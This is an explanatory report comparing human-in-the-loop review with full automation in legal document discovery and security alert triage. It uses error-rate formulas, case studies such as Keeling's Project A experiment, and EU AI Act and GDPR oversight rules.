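# Whether human review corrects more errors than full automation in legal and security work

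## What is compared and how errors are counted

In human-in-the-loop review, a person sees a machine's output and can change it before it takes effect. Under full automation, the output takes effect without anyone checking it first. Law firms, companies and government agencies use software to classify documents, draft filings, judge security alerts and flag suspected fraud, and many of them have a person review the output to catch errors. Reviewers correct some errors but introduce others by changing outputs that were right. The reviewed system is more accurate than the machine alone only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce.

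### Two tasks and four arrangements

In litigation, each side must hand over the documents that answer the other side's requests, except those protected by legal privilege. In this process, called discovery, each email or file in the collection is classified as relevant to the lawsuit or not. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, distinguish "relevant" documents, which bear on the subject matter, from "responsive" ones, which a party must produce on request, but note that lawyers often use the words interchangeably. Traditionally, a first-pass reviewer, who is a junior or contract lawyer, labels the documents before any expert sees them. In technology-assisted review, software ranks or classifies the documents after learning from human decisions or written instructions.

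The security task has the same structure. Monitoring software raises alerts, and a person or a program must decide whether each one is an attack. Alert triage means deciding which alerts to dismiss and which to investigate. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), a guide from the US standards institute, notes that the volume of suspicious events is generally quite high and advises organisations to filter them to a subset that people can examine.

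An organisation can arrange either task in four ways:

- A person works alone and sees no machine verdict.
- The machine works alone. Security software that quarantines a malicious file by itself is an example, and one that NIST suggests organisations consider.
- The machine judges every item and a person reviews every output.
- The machine judges every item and a person reviews only some of the outputs, such as the documents that the software marked relevant.

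Much of the research compares a person alone with a person helped by a machine, which cannot settle whether review beats full automation. Suppose an analyst working alone judges 80% of alerts correctly, the software alone judges 92% correctly, and the analyst reviewing the software's verdicts reaches 88%. A study of the analyst with and without the software would find an eight-point gain, even though review is four points less accurate than full automation.

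Most experiments don't measure how well the AI does alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that also scored the AI alone, and in those the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. This counts against review only indirectly, because the better performer was sometimes the person and the experiments covered many kinds of joint work besides checking. Results also varied enormously between experiments.

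### The error rate after review

Let *e* be the machine error rate, the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong. The reviewer's error-catch rate, *c*, is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. The false-override rate, *r*, is the share of the machine's correct outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes recording much the same outcomes for software that reads invoices and bank statements, and adds a class for ambiguous cases that the reviewer passes to someone else.

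"Wrong" here means in conflict with the reference standard, which is the set of judgments counted as correct when someone scores the process. People usually supply those judgments and can make mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows algebraically that treating fallible judgments as the truth biases the measured accuracy.

After review, the wrong outputs consist of machine errors that the reviewer let through, *e*(1 − *c*), and correct outputs that the reviewer spoiled, (1 − *e*)*r*:

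error rate after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*r*

Review helps when this sum is smaller than *e*. Subtracting *e*(1 − *c*) from both sides turns the condition into (1 − *e*)*r* < *ec*, which is to say that the reviewer must spoil fewer outputs than they fix. Solving for *e* gives

*e* > *r* / (*c* + *r*)

The right-hand side is the break-even error rate, the machine error rate below which review adds more errors than it removes.

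Suppose a machine gets 10% of its outputs wrong, and a reviewer fixes 40% of those errors but spoils 3% of the correct outputs. Of 1,000 outputs, 100 are wrong. The reviewer fixes 40 of them and spoils 27 of the 900 correct ones, which leaves 87 errors, so review lowers the error rate to 8.7%. If the machine gets only 1% wrong, the same reviewer fixes four of the ten errors but spoils about 30 of the 990 correct outputs, and the error rate rises to about 3.6%. This reviewer reduces errors only when the machine's error rate is above 0.03/0.43, or about 7%.

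The break-even rate depends only on the ratio of *r* to *c*. Doubling the catch rate to 80% or halving the false-override rate to 1.5% lowers it to 3.6%. The more accurate the machine, the lower the ratio must be for review to reduce errors overall. At a machine error rate of 1%, a reviewer who catches 40% of errors must spoil fewer than about four of every thousand correct outputs. A reviewer who approves everything has *c* = *r* = 0, and takes time without changing the error rate.

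Measuring *c* requires knowing where the errors are, so experimenters usually add known errors, called seeded errors, to a reviewer's normal work and count how many the reviewer catches. *EduPanel* (2026) reports such a test on experts who checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the seeded errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct outputs. If every objection had led to a change, the break-even rate would have been 10/54, or nearly 19%. Assessing teaching videos is very different from reviewing intrusion alerts, but the example shows how quickly false alarms raise the break-even rate.

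The same person's *c* and *r* can vary. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without seeking or weighing contrary evidence, lowers the catch rate. Detection also falls as a person keeps watching for infrequent events (the vigilance decrement), and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect). A better machine makes its own errors rarer, so the calculation at 1%, which kept *c* at 40%, may well overstate the reviewer's performance unless false overrides also become less common.

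Complementarity means that people and machines err on different items, so a combination could beat both. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured it on 3,957 questions, comparing the AI model Sonnet with the most common answer of three human raters. The model got 65.3% right and the unassisted raters 62.5%. The raters were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which to trust would have scored 78.0%. Replacing every model answer with the raters' answer would have gained 12.7 points and lost 15.5, which is the same calculation as the error formula. The potential benefit of combining them can shrink when people see the machine's suggestions. Raters who saw candidate answers from the model were right on 20.6% of the questions it got wrong, compared with 36.7% for unassisted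 raters, although the researchers did not establish that raters were assigned to the conditions at random.

### Reviewing only some outputs

Few teams have time to review every output properly. If 2,000 alerts arrive in a day and each needs six minutes, the team needs 200 hours of analyst time, but ten analysts working seven hours each supply only 70. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) divides the available time by the time needed to get a coverage ratio, which is 35% here. When the ratio is below 100%, some outputs go unreviewed or each gets less attention than it needs, so reviewers are less likely to detect errors.

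Reviewing only the outputs most likely to be wrong can also leave fewer errors than reviewing everything. Suppose a machine produces 10,000 outputs with 100 errors, and half of those errors are among the 500 outputs with the lowest confidence scores. A reviewer who corrects 40% of errors and introduces errors into 3% of correct outputs would raise the total to about 357 errors by checking everything. If the same reviewer checked only those 500 outputs, where the error rate is 10%, they would fix 20 errors and add about 14, reducing the total to about 94.

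*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) formalises this design with two thresholds. The machine accepts items that score above the upper threshold and rejects those below the lower one, and a person decides the rest. The model assumes that the person never errs, so it leaves out false overrides. It also depends on scores that separate right answers from wrong ones, because the person never sees errors the machine makes with high confidence. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, calibration method and human-model pairing. Even after they picked the best routing rule for each, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the human or the model alone.

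### Recall, precision and what the reviewer never sees

A single error rate can mislead when the items sought are rare. If 1,000 documents in a collection of 10,000 are relevant, software that marks every document irrelevant has an error rate of 10%, yet finds none of the relevant ones. Recall is the share of all relevant items that a process finds. Precision is the share of the items it selects that are relevant. The invented counts below show both, first for software alone and then with a person checking the documents it selected.

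| Documents | Software alone | After review of the selected documents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Relevant and selected | 700 | 490 |
| Relevant but left out | 300 | 510 |
| Irrelevant but selected | 700 | 70 |
| Irrelevant and left out | 8,300 | 8,930 |

The software finds 700 of the 1,000 relevant documents, a recall of 70%. It selects 1,400 documents in all, so its precision is 50%. High precision does not indicate high recall. Grossman and Cormack recount a 1985 experiment by David Blair and M. E. Maron in which lawyers and paralegals searched a collection until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. They had found 20% on average, with a precision of 79%.

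The right-hand column shows one-sided review, in which the reviewer sees only the documents the machine selected and cannot recover those it missed. The reviewer removes 630 irrelevant documents and wrongly rejects 210 relevant ones. Whether review helps depends on the measure, because the overall error rate falls from 10% to 5.8% and precision rises to 87.5%, but recall drops from 70% to 49%.

One-sided review cannot raise recall, whatever numbers are used, because the final recall is the machine's recall multiplied by the reviewer's. Grossman and Cormack use the same figures (70% × 70% = 49%) because they hold that a competent reviewer identifies at most about 70% of the relevant documents they are shown. They add that parties rarely produce keyword search results without manual review, so the recall that matters to the other side is usually the recall after review.

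A security analyst who sees only alerts cannot catch an attack that raised none. One remedy is to have people review some of the cases the system did not flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for US food-assistance benefits, comparing review of only AI-flagged cases with a combined scheme in which unflagged cases could still receive ordinary review. When the simulated AI flagged 60% of the detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target under flagged-only review and 25 under the combined scheme.

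*There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, describes the elusion test, which uses a random sample of the documents that nobody plans to produce or review to estimate how many of them are relevant. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that relying on this sample alone can overestimate recall. In the table's example, an elusion test would account for the 300 relevant documents that the software discarded but not the 210 that the reviewer rejected. Recall would appear to be 62% (490 of 790) when it is actually 49% (490 of 1,000).

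Anyone who fills in such a table must also choose whose decisions it records. Lewis, Gray and colleagues (2023), in *Defining Effectiveness in One-Phase Technology-Assisted Review*, attribute a persistent confusion in the field to conflicting assumptions about what counts as the "prediction". Comparing human review with full automation requires scoring both sets of decisions against the same reference standard.

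### When errors cost different amounts

The formula so far treats all errors as equal, but security teams don't. Suppose 20 of 1,000 alerts are real attacks. The software alone dismisses five attacks and escalates 15 harmless alerts, for 20 errors. A reviewer then checks every verdict, correcting 40% of the errors and wrongly reversing 3% of the correct verdicts. Review roughly doubles total errors, to about 41, but missed attacks fall from five to about 3.5. Needless investigations rise from 15 to about 38, because the reviewer wrongly escalates 3% of the 965 harmless alerts that the software had correctly dismissed.

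But if a needless investigation wastes one hour and a missed intrusion does harm equivalent to 1,000 lost hours, review reduces the total loss from errors from 5,015 hours to about 3,490. Spending five minutes reviewing each alert adds only 83 hours. With these numbers, review is worthwhile whenever the harm from a missed intrusion exceeds about 70 hours. The direction of the overrides matters as well as their number. If the reviewer had instead dismissed three of the 15 attacks that the software rightly escalated, missed attacks would have risen from five to six.

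Under Lonkar's general rule, review is worthwhile when the machine's chance of error exceeds the chance of error remaining after review plus *k*/*L*, where *k* is the cost of a review and *L* is the cost of an error. Putting the earlier formula into this rule gives a break-even machine error rate of (*r* + *k*/*L*) / (*c* + *r*). In the test in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), each lookup took three minutes and an escaped error counted as ten hours, so checking every line took 27 minutes and was worthwhile above an error rate of 27/600, or 4.5%. The reviewer in that test was itself an AI model, and it caught every seeded error where it checked. With the same times, using a reviewer with a 40% catch rate (*c*) and a 3% false-override rate (*r*) would be worthwhile only above a machine error rate of about 17%.

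### Drafts and other open-ended outputs

A relevance label has two values, so changing a wrong one makes it right. In a draft contract or a case summary, a reviewer can notice an error and repair it wrongly. The catch rate, *c*, is then the share of errors noticed multiplied by the share of those repaired properly. A reviewer who notices 60% of errors and properly repairs two-thirds of those has a *c* of 40%. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026), on summaries of witnesses' sworn pre-trial testimony, also separates noticing from repairing. When a possible flaw is highlighted, the lawyer must still find the correct statement and make the edit.

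When a machine writes drafts, how accurate it looks also depends on whether errors are counted per statement or per draft. If it gets 1% of its factual statements wrong, independently of one another, then about 40% of drafts with 50 such statements contain at least one error. So *c* and *r* have to use the same unit as *e*.

Some reviewers notice an error but do nothing about it. In the *EduPanel* test, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors when asked whether they agreed with the AI, but revised only 21% of their own ratings on those items. They revised 17% where the AI had been right.

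## Four views on human review

Most arguments about human review depend on the likely catch rate and false-override rate. Some lawyers and security researchers expect skilled reviewers to correct far more errors than they introduce. Others infer from experiments that reviewers whose judgement is worse than the machine's make its results worse. A third group would keep review only for the outputs where it is likely to improve results. A fourth holds that organisations owe people human review even if it adds errors, because someone must answer for a decision and the person it affects must be able to contest it.

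### Review catches what machines miss

Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2020), in *Humans Against the Machines*, call human review "indispensable" to discovery. They are lawyers and consultants who use technology-assisted review in almost all their cases and credit it with saving time and money, but they oppose handing over the documents it selects unless lawyers have done a final check.

One reason is that software selects irrelevant documents along with relevant ones. If a team sets it to find 75% of the relevant documents and tests show a precision of 80%, the team expects one in five of the selected documents to be irrelevant but doesn't know which. According to Keeling and colleagues, a lawyer who removes those documents is confirming the test result, since the test predicted that many errors. But the test predicts only the number of irrelevant documents, and a reviewer can remove that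 number while mistakenly including some relevant ones.

Keeling and colleagues also distinguish relevance from importance. The software scores how closely a document resembles those that lawyers have marked relevant, but that score is a poor guide to whether anyone will use the document at trial. In a survey they cite, based on 2008 data from major cases that went to trial, the parties handed over almost five million pages on average and marked only 4,772 as exhibits. Keeling and colleagues think lawyers find those few pages much more reliably than software does.

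The most harmful mistakes involve privilege. A relevant document can still be privileged, so a correct relevance label doesn't make it safe to hand over. A party that discloses a privileged document by accident can lose the privilege in that document, or in every document on the same subject. In a 2017 Ohio case that Keeling and colleagues cite, a federal court held that a party had waived privilege in 43 documents it produced by accident, even though the two sides had agreed that accidental production would not waive it. A review that catches one privileged document may therefore be worthwhile even when it introduces many errors that do less harm.

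*Stop Trying To Take Humans Out Of Security Operations*, by the research and consulting firm Forrester, describes cybersecurity as a fight between humans in which the most devastating attacks are the unexpected ones. Software that learned from past attacks may do badly against a new method, whereas an analyst might notice it from knowing that the payroll server never contacts outside addresses at night. In *The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers*, Tilbury and Flowerday (2024) want experienced analysts to stay at the core of security work, but don't assume that they will catch errors unprompted. To counter automation bias, they advise organisations to fit automation to particular tasks and processes, evaluate its performance and involve analysts in training it.

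Review improves accuracy in this way only if reviewers have information that the software lacks and use it mostly to correct errors. That information can also mislead them. For example, an analyst who knows that the finance director is travelling might dismiss a foreign login that the software had correctly flagged as someone using her stolen password.

### A weaker reviewer subtracts accuracy

Suppose software gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right, and a reviewer working alone would get 800 right. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 260 questions. The reviewer is right on 80 of those and the software on 180. A reviewer who always prefers their own judgement will therefore fix 80 errors and add 180, raising the total from 100 to 200, the same number the reviewer would make alone.

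Experiments give this reasoning some support. A pooled analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, summarised in *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), found that combining people with AI reduced accuracy where the AI was the better judge and increased it where the AI wasn't. Wilson and colleagues infer that better models may lead to worse outcomes. That goes further than the finding, because the analysis measured losses against the better of the person or the AI alone. If a machine's accuracy improves from 80% to 95% and the reviewed system's improves from 85% to 90%, review goes from raising accuracy to lowering it, but the reviewed results are still better than before.

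The inference also assumes that the reviewer cannot tell when to overrule the software. In the example above, a reviewer who overruled it only when very sure might change 60 answers, 40 of them correctly. Errors would fall from 100 to 80, even though the reviewer is less accurate than the software. Review helps if most of the reviewer's changes are right, and the reviewer's accuracy when working alone does not determine that.

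The US Justice Department's Antitrust Division has come close to this view in practice. Keeling and colleagues quote Tracy Greer, a senior attorney there, who wrote in 2014 that relevance judgments made in manual review are less accurate and almost certainly inconsistent among reviewers. In a 2017 paper, she wrote that the Division would not let a party recheck relevance while checking for privilege. Keeling and colleagues object that lawyers who found an employee's medical records or family photographs could not then mark them as irrelevant. The Division receives the documents, so it has an interest in fewer being removed, whatever the effect on accuracy.

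Grossman and Cormack (2021) make a narrower claim in *Reaffirming the Superiority of Human Attorneys in Legal Document Review*. Replying to Keeling and colleagues, whose figures they dispute, they argue that human screening of the documents software selects raises precision but lowers recall. They call this conclusion "unremarkable" and do not use it to argue for automation in general. Whether the trade-off is a good one depends partly on which side is judging, because the party producing the documents hands over fewer irrelevant files, while the party that requested them loses some of the evidence it is entitled to.

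### Review should be selective and built for verification

A reviewer who is less accurate than the machine overall can still help if people and machines make mistakes on different items and checking an answer is quicker than producing one. People who emphasise these conditions want organisations to select for review the outputs a person is likely to improve, and to show reviewers the evidence they need to check them quickly.

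Quick checks work best on errors that are visible in the output, which omissions usually aren't. A lawyer can confirm a citation by opening the case and reading the passage, which takes far less time than writing the argument. But to discover that a draft omits an important precedent, the lawyer may have to repeat the research. Similarly, software can show a security analyst the suspicious connection that led it to escalate an alert, but confirming that a dismissed alert was harmless may take a full investigation.

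In security, similar proposals divide the work by type of task. *Humans and Automation*, a review of research on security operations, recommends more automation for well-defined processes and for less severe, well-understood threats, with analysts overseeing the ambiguous ones. It also recommends that tools present alerts so that analysts can piece together how an intrusion unfolded. Ibrahim, Sarker and Camtepe (2025) propose a framework with tiers of autonomy that takes account of a task's complexity, criticality and risk.

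Practitioners seem to think in similar terms. Roch, Sievers and colleagues interviewed 27 security experts for *Navigating Autonomy*, and the experts assigned tasks to AI, people or both according to the skills they attributed to each. Tilbury and Flowerday (2025) surveyed 720 analysts for *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* and found that they favoured either fully human or fully automated handling, with little interest in anything in between. Neither study measured whether the preferred division of work produced fewer errors.

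Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, did score the AI alone. They put questions on specialist knowledge, factual claims, long documents and deception to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and to more than 420 people recruited online. On 952 test questions, the model got 68.9% right, compared with 49.9% for the majority answer of people working without its help. Using confidence scores to choose between the two raised accuracy to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, so choosing perfectly between the two would have added 8.9 points instead of 0.4. The confidence scores helped little because the model was often about as confident when wrong as when right.

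The researchers then showed people the model's two most likely answers to questions it had low confidence in. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the model alone. That 0.6-point margin is tiny for a test set of 122 questions. Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions, and their accuracy did not rise significantly on questions the model got wrong.

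Xu and colleagues tested a design closer to review built for verification. The model broke each question into parts, and people answered the parts where its confidence was low. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long documents and by 10 on a test of factual search, but it didn't improve on detecting deception. The deception result may be the most relevant to security, where attackers try to look harmless. But the participants weren't security or legal professionals, and experts might catch errors they missed.

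### Review is owed whatever it does to accuracy

Software wrongly accused thousands of people in Michigan of benefit fraud. People in that position need reasons, a chance to reply and an official with the power to change the decision, not just a low average error rate. Corrêa's *Better Together* identifies accountability as one of the links between human oversight and fairness, because the law can assign oversight to a natural person. A court can question that person, and an employer or professional body can discipline them.

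On this view, a small increase in errors may be acceptable if it means that someone can explain and defend the decisions. That doesn't always require review before a decision takes effect. An organisation can accept responsibility for a fully automated process and let people appeal to a human official. Appeals work less well when the harm is hard to reverse. If an agency wrongly stops a benefit, it can repay the money, though the claimant may already have missed the rent. But opposing lawyers who have read a privileged document can't forget what it said.

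#### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of possible automation bias. The article does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

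Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, has a stricter rule. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

The benefit of a second reviewer depends on whether the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each independently accepts 30% of false matches, both will accept only 9%. If both mistake the same lookalikes for matches, the figure stays near 30%. Requiring both to accept a match also blocks some correct ones. If each independently rejects 5% of correct matches, together they will block almost 10%.

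Organisations that use high-risk systems have their own duty under Article 26(2) to assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority. *EU AI Act Human Oversight*, a guide on an independent website, argues that authority is most often missing of the three. If a manager reviews every override as an exception, the overseer has little real power to overrule the system.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act after delays in preparing technical standards and national enforcement arrangements. According to the National Law Review, the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for high-risk AI built into regulated products is now 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on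 AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The regulation also requires organisations only to support the development of their staff's AI literacy, where previously they had to ensure it.

Most document review by law firms and most alert triage will probably remain outside Article 14 even then. Annex III, the Act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses, includes AI that helps courts research or apply the law and AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. It does not include discovery software, and its entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

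#### Data protection and lawyers' duties

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. It can do this after the decision, so Article 22 does not always require someone to check each output first.

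American lawyers are personally responsible for what they file. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a document to a federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis and that its factual claims have supporting evidence or are likely to have it after further investigation. The court can impose sanctions for a breach. The duty is the same whether the lawyer, a colleague or a machine wrote the draft.

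The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies its model rules of professional conduct to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, and each state sets its own binding rules. Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* explains that lawyers must review AI output before submitting it to a court and correct any false statements of law or fact, misleading arguments and failures to cite controlling authority. Managing lawyers must also set clear policies on AI use and supervise their staff.

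Opinion 512 says that a tool designed for legal work "may require less independent verification", particularly if the lawyer's earlier experience with it gives good reason to rely on it. Mississippi's bar has adopted the same wording, but an article in the National Law Review calls the guidance wrong. Good experience with a tool is evidence that its error rate is low, but it can also lead a lawyer to check less carefully, and dozens of correct citations do not guarantee that the next one exists.

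### Nominal oversight and "humanwashing"

An organisation can give someone the job of reviewing a machine's decisions without giving them the time, information or authority to do it. If it then uses phrases such as "human in the loop" to make the system sound safe, without showing what the person contributes, Wilson and colleagues call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They draw on Ben Green, who argued in 2022 that human oversight policies rest on an unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. In his view, those policies let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm.

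The GDPR can create this incentive. Because Article 22 covers decisions based *solely* on automated processing, an organisation might add a reviewer who approves everything and then claim that the article no longer applies. The affected person would lose the article's protections without gaining a real review. Wilson and colleagues note that the UK's data protection regulator insists human input must be "meaningful", but they find that organisations rarely explain how they will achieve this.

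People who defend oversight on grounds of accountability can reply that rubber-stamping doesn't meet their standard either. Article 14 refers to systems that people can "effectively" oversee, and someone who cannot change a decision cannot properly answer for it. On this view, the duty includes reviewing well, so organisations need some way to show that they do. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a system has an override button and a trained person to press it, but a reviewer who never catches an error could still pass.

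### Three factual disagreements

Much of the dispute can be tested with evidence, starting with whether reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. Keeling and colleagues expect lawyers to improve the result when experts guide them and check their work, while advocates of automation expect review to make results worse once the machine is clearly more accurate than the reviewer. The answer also matters to defenders of oversight. Under Article 14, oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and review that adds harmful errors would work against that aim.

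People also disagree about whether reviewers' errors are independent of the machine's. The results from Xu and colleagues allow a rough check. If people and the model had erred independently within each of the eight sets of test questions, people would have been right and the model wrong on about 12% of questions. The actual figure was 8.9%, which suggests that questions that were hard for the model tended to be hard for people too. Those people had not seen the model's answers. A reviewer who has seen them may accept wrong answers they would otherwise have avoided. A reviewer with outside information, such as knowledge of a client's business, may share fewer of the machine's errors.

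Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an "accuracy-trust paradox" in which people come to trust an accurate system and become less likely to notice when it fails, so a more capable system is harder to supervise. If a machine errs 1% of the time, a reviewer who catches 40% of its errors can wrongly override about four in every thousand correct outputs before review adds more errors than it removes. If the catch rate fell to 10%, that limit would drop to about one in a thousand. But reviewers who trust a machine more may also overrule it less often when it is right.

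## Lawyers rechecking machine-selected documents in litigation

Litigation offers direct evidence on whether reviewers correct more errors than they introduce, because an expert can label a sample of documents and score the software's selection before and after lawyers recheck it. Most of the numbers come from two case studies led by Robert Keeling, published in 2020 and 2026. Grossman and Cormack disputed both studies.

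### From collection to production

Technology-assisted review begins with someone telling the software what counts as relevant. In the older method, predictive coding, lawyers label a set of training documents. An algorithm learns which words and combinations of words mark the relevant ones, and the resulting model scores every remaining document. Keeling and colleagues note that lawyers often work with subject-matter experts to make sure the training labels are accurate.

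Generative AI can work from written instructions instead. Senior lawyers already write human reviewers a protocol, which may run from a few pages to dozens. *Beyond the Bar*, a study of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo in a live legal matter, used such a protocol as the prompt, so the models received much the same guidance as a contract lawyer would.

The software then ranks the documents by score or sorts them into categories such as "highly responsive" and "marginal", and the team chooses a cut-off. A lower cut-off raises recall but lets in more irrelevant documents. Keeling and colleagues put typical recall for a discovery request at 75% to 80%. Lawyers usually read only a sample of the documents below the cut-off, to check for relevant ones.

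First-pass reviewers read the documents above the cut-off and label each one. Lawyers remove the privileged documents, and the party hands over the rest. It may also hand over "family members" of relevant documents, such as the attachments to a relevant email, even if they scored below the cut-off.

Continuous active learning, which ACEDS says is probably the most widely used method, combines several of these steps. The software keeps showing reviewers the highest-scoring documents they haven't read, and each decision retrains the model. Reviewers stop when few of the new documents are relevant.

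Processes differ in how they handle disagreements between the software and the first-pass reviewer. In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) call a process "filtered" if the party produces only documents that the software selected and a first-pass reviewer also accepted, which makes it human-in-the-loop review of the selected documents. In an "unfiltered" process, the software's selection stands regardless of a reviewer's judgment, so the relevance decision is fully automated, although lawyers may still check for privilege. Continuous active learning is normally filtered, because a person has accepted every document produced, apart from document family members.

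### Early comparisons with manual review

Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot published one of the two studies that persuaded many lawyers to trust the software. Their 2010 paper used about two million documents that more than 200 lawyers had read for an antitrust investigation of a corporate merger. Two new human teams relabelled a sample of 5,000 documents, and two software companies classified most of the full collection. The researchers scored all four against the original lawyers' labels. They also created a second reference standard by having a senior litigator settle the documents on which the two human teams disagreed. The figures below, as Keeling and colleagues report them, show recall followed by precision.

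| Team | Scored against the original review | Scored against the settled labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human team A | 48.8% / 19.7% | 77.1% / 60.9% |
| Human team B | 53.9% / 18.2% | 83.6% / 55.5% |
| Software C | 45.8% / 27.1% | Not reported |
| Software D | 52.7% / 29.4% | Not reported |

The software had similar recall to the human teams and better precision when measured against the original review. Roitblat and his co-authors concluded that it was at least as accurate as a second human review. Keeling and colleagues object that the original labels came from hundreds of lawyers who were themselves inconsistent, so a mismatch could be an error in the original labels. One software company had also used the settled labels to prepare its results. The second column has a weakness too, because the litigator saw only the documents on which teams A and B disagreed and could not correct mistakes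 that both had made.

Grossman and Cormack's 2011 study used data from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a research programme that builds shared test collections. In TREC's 2009 exercise, eleven teams used software to search emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron for documents on seven topics. Human assessors, mostly law students, labelled samples of the documents. The teams could appeal against labels that conflicted with their own, and the lawyer responsible for each topic decided the appeals.

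Grossman and Cormack used the assessors' labels before appeal as a stand-in for manual review and compared them with the results of the two best teams. Across five topics, the technology-assisted results averaged 76.7% recall and 84.7% precision, against 59.3% and 31.7% for manual review. The difference in average recall came mostly from two topics on which the manual reviewers had very low recall. On the other three, their recall was close to the teams' or higher.

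Keeling and colleagues point out that the two teams were the best of eleven. The average recall of all 24 sets of results submitted to the exercise was 41.4%, below the manual figure. They also argue that the appeals favoured the teams, because the human assessors took no part in them. More importantly, people on the teams had corrected the software's output before submitting it. The study therefore compared manual review with software plus human checking, and the checking may account for much of the teams' high precision.

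Neither study compared software alone with the same software followed by human review, but both influenced the courts. In 2012, a federal court in New York relied heavily on them in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, which appears to have been the first decision to approve predictive coding. As of May 2026, courts had yet to address the use of generative AI in document collection, according to *TAR and Feather Them* (Boscolo, Harmon and Rogers, 2026).

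### The dispute over Keeling's 2020 experiment

The 2020 article by Keeling and colleagues made the missing comparison using a real matter, "Project A", in which the party produced almost four million documents. The team had set the software's cut-off to reach 75% recall. From the documents above the cut-off, the researchers drew a random sample of 1,602 that first-pass reviewers had already labelled, and experts labelled them again without seeing the earlier decisions. The article reported that human review had raised precision from 80.69% to 96.4% and lowered recall by 2.67 percentage points.

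Grossman and Cormack replied in 2021 that these figures were wrong. The article had left out some of the counts needed to check them, so they calculated the missing counts from the others. If 80.69% of the 1,602 documents were relevant, the software had selected 1,293 relevant documents and 309 irrelevant ones. Reviewers had rejected 218 documents, and the experts considered 57 of those relevant. The other 161 rejections were correct, which gives a catch rate of 52% (161 of 309) and a false-override rate of 4.4% (57 of 1,293). On these numbers, precision rose only to 89.3%, and recall fell from 75% to 71.7%.

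Keeling and colleagues admitted a miscalculation without explaining it, but the figures suggest how it happened. Reviewers had wrongly rejected 57 relevant documents in the sample of 1,602. The other 1,545 make up 96.4% of the sample, but that share is not precision, because it counts every irrelevant document the reviewers left in as a success. Multiplying it by the software's 75% recall also gives 72.33%, the recall in the original article.

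In their reply, Keeling and colleagues published the full counts, which replace Grossman and Cormack's estimates.

| First-pass decision | Relevant, according to the experts | Irrelevant, according to the experts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Kept | 1,190 | 194 |
| Removed | 57 | 161 |
| All documents selected by the software | 1,247 | 355 |

The reviewers did slightly worse than their critics had estimated. They caught 45% of the wrong selections (161 of 355) and removed 4.6% of the correct ones (57 of 1,247). Precision rose from 77.8% to 86.0%, while recall fell from 75% to 71.6%. Errors among the selected documents dropped from 355 to 251, so review made this selection more accurate. The software had been wrong on 22% of its selections. By the break-even formula, the same reviewers would have added more errors than they corrected if that rate had been below about 9%.

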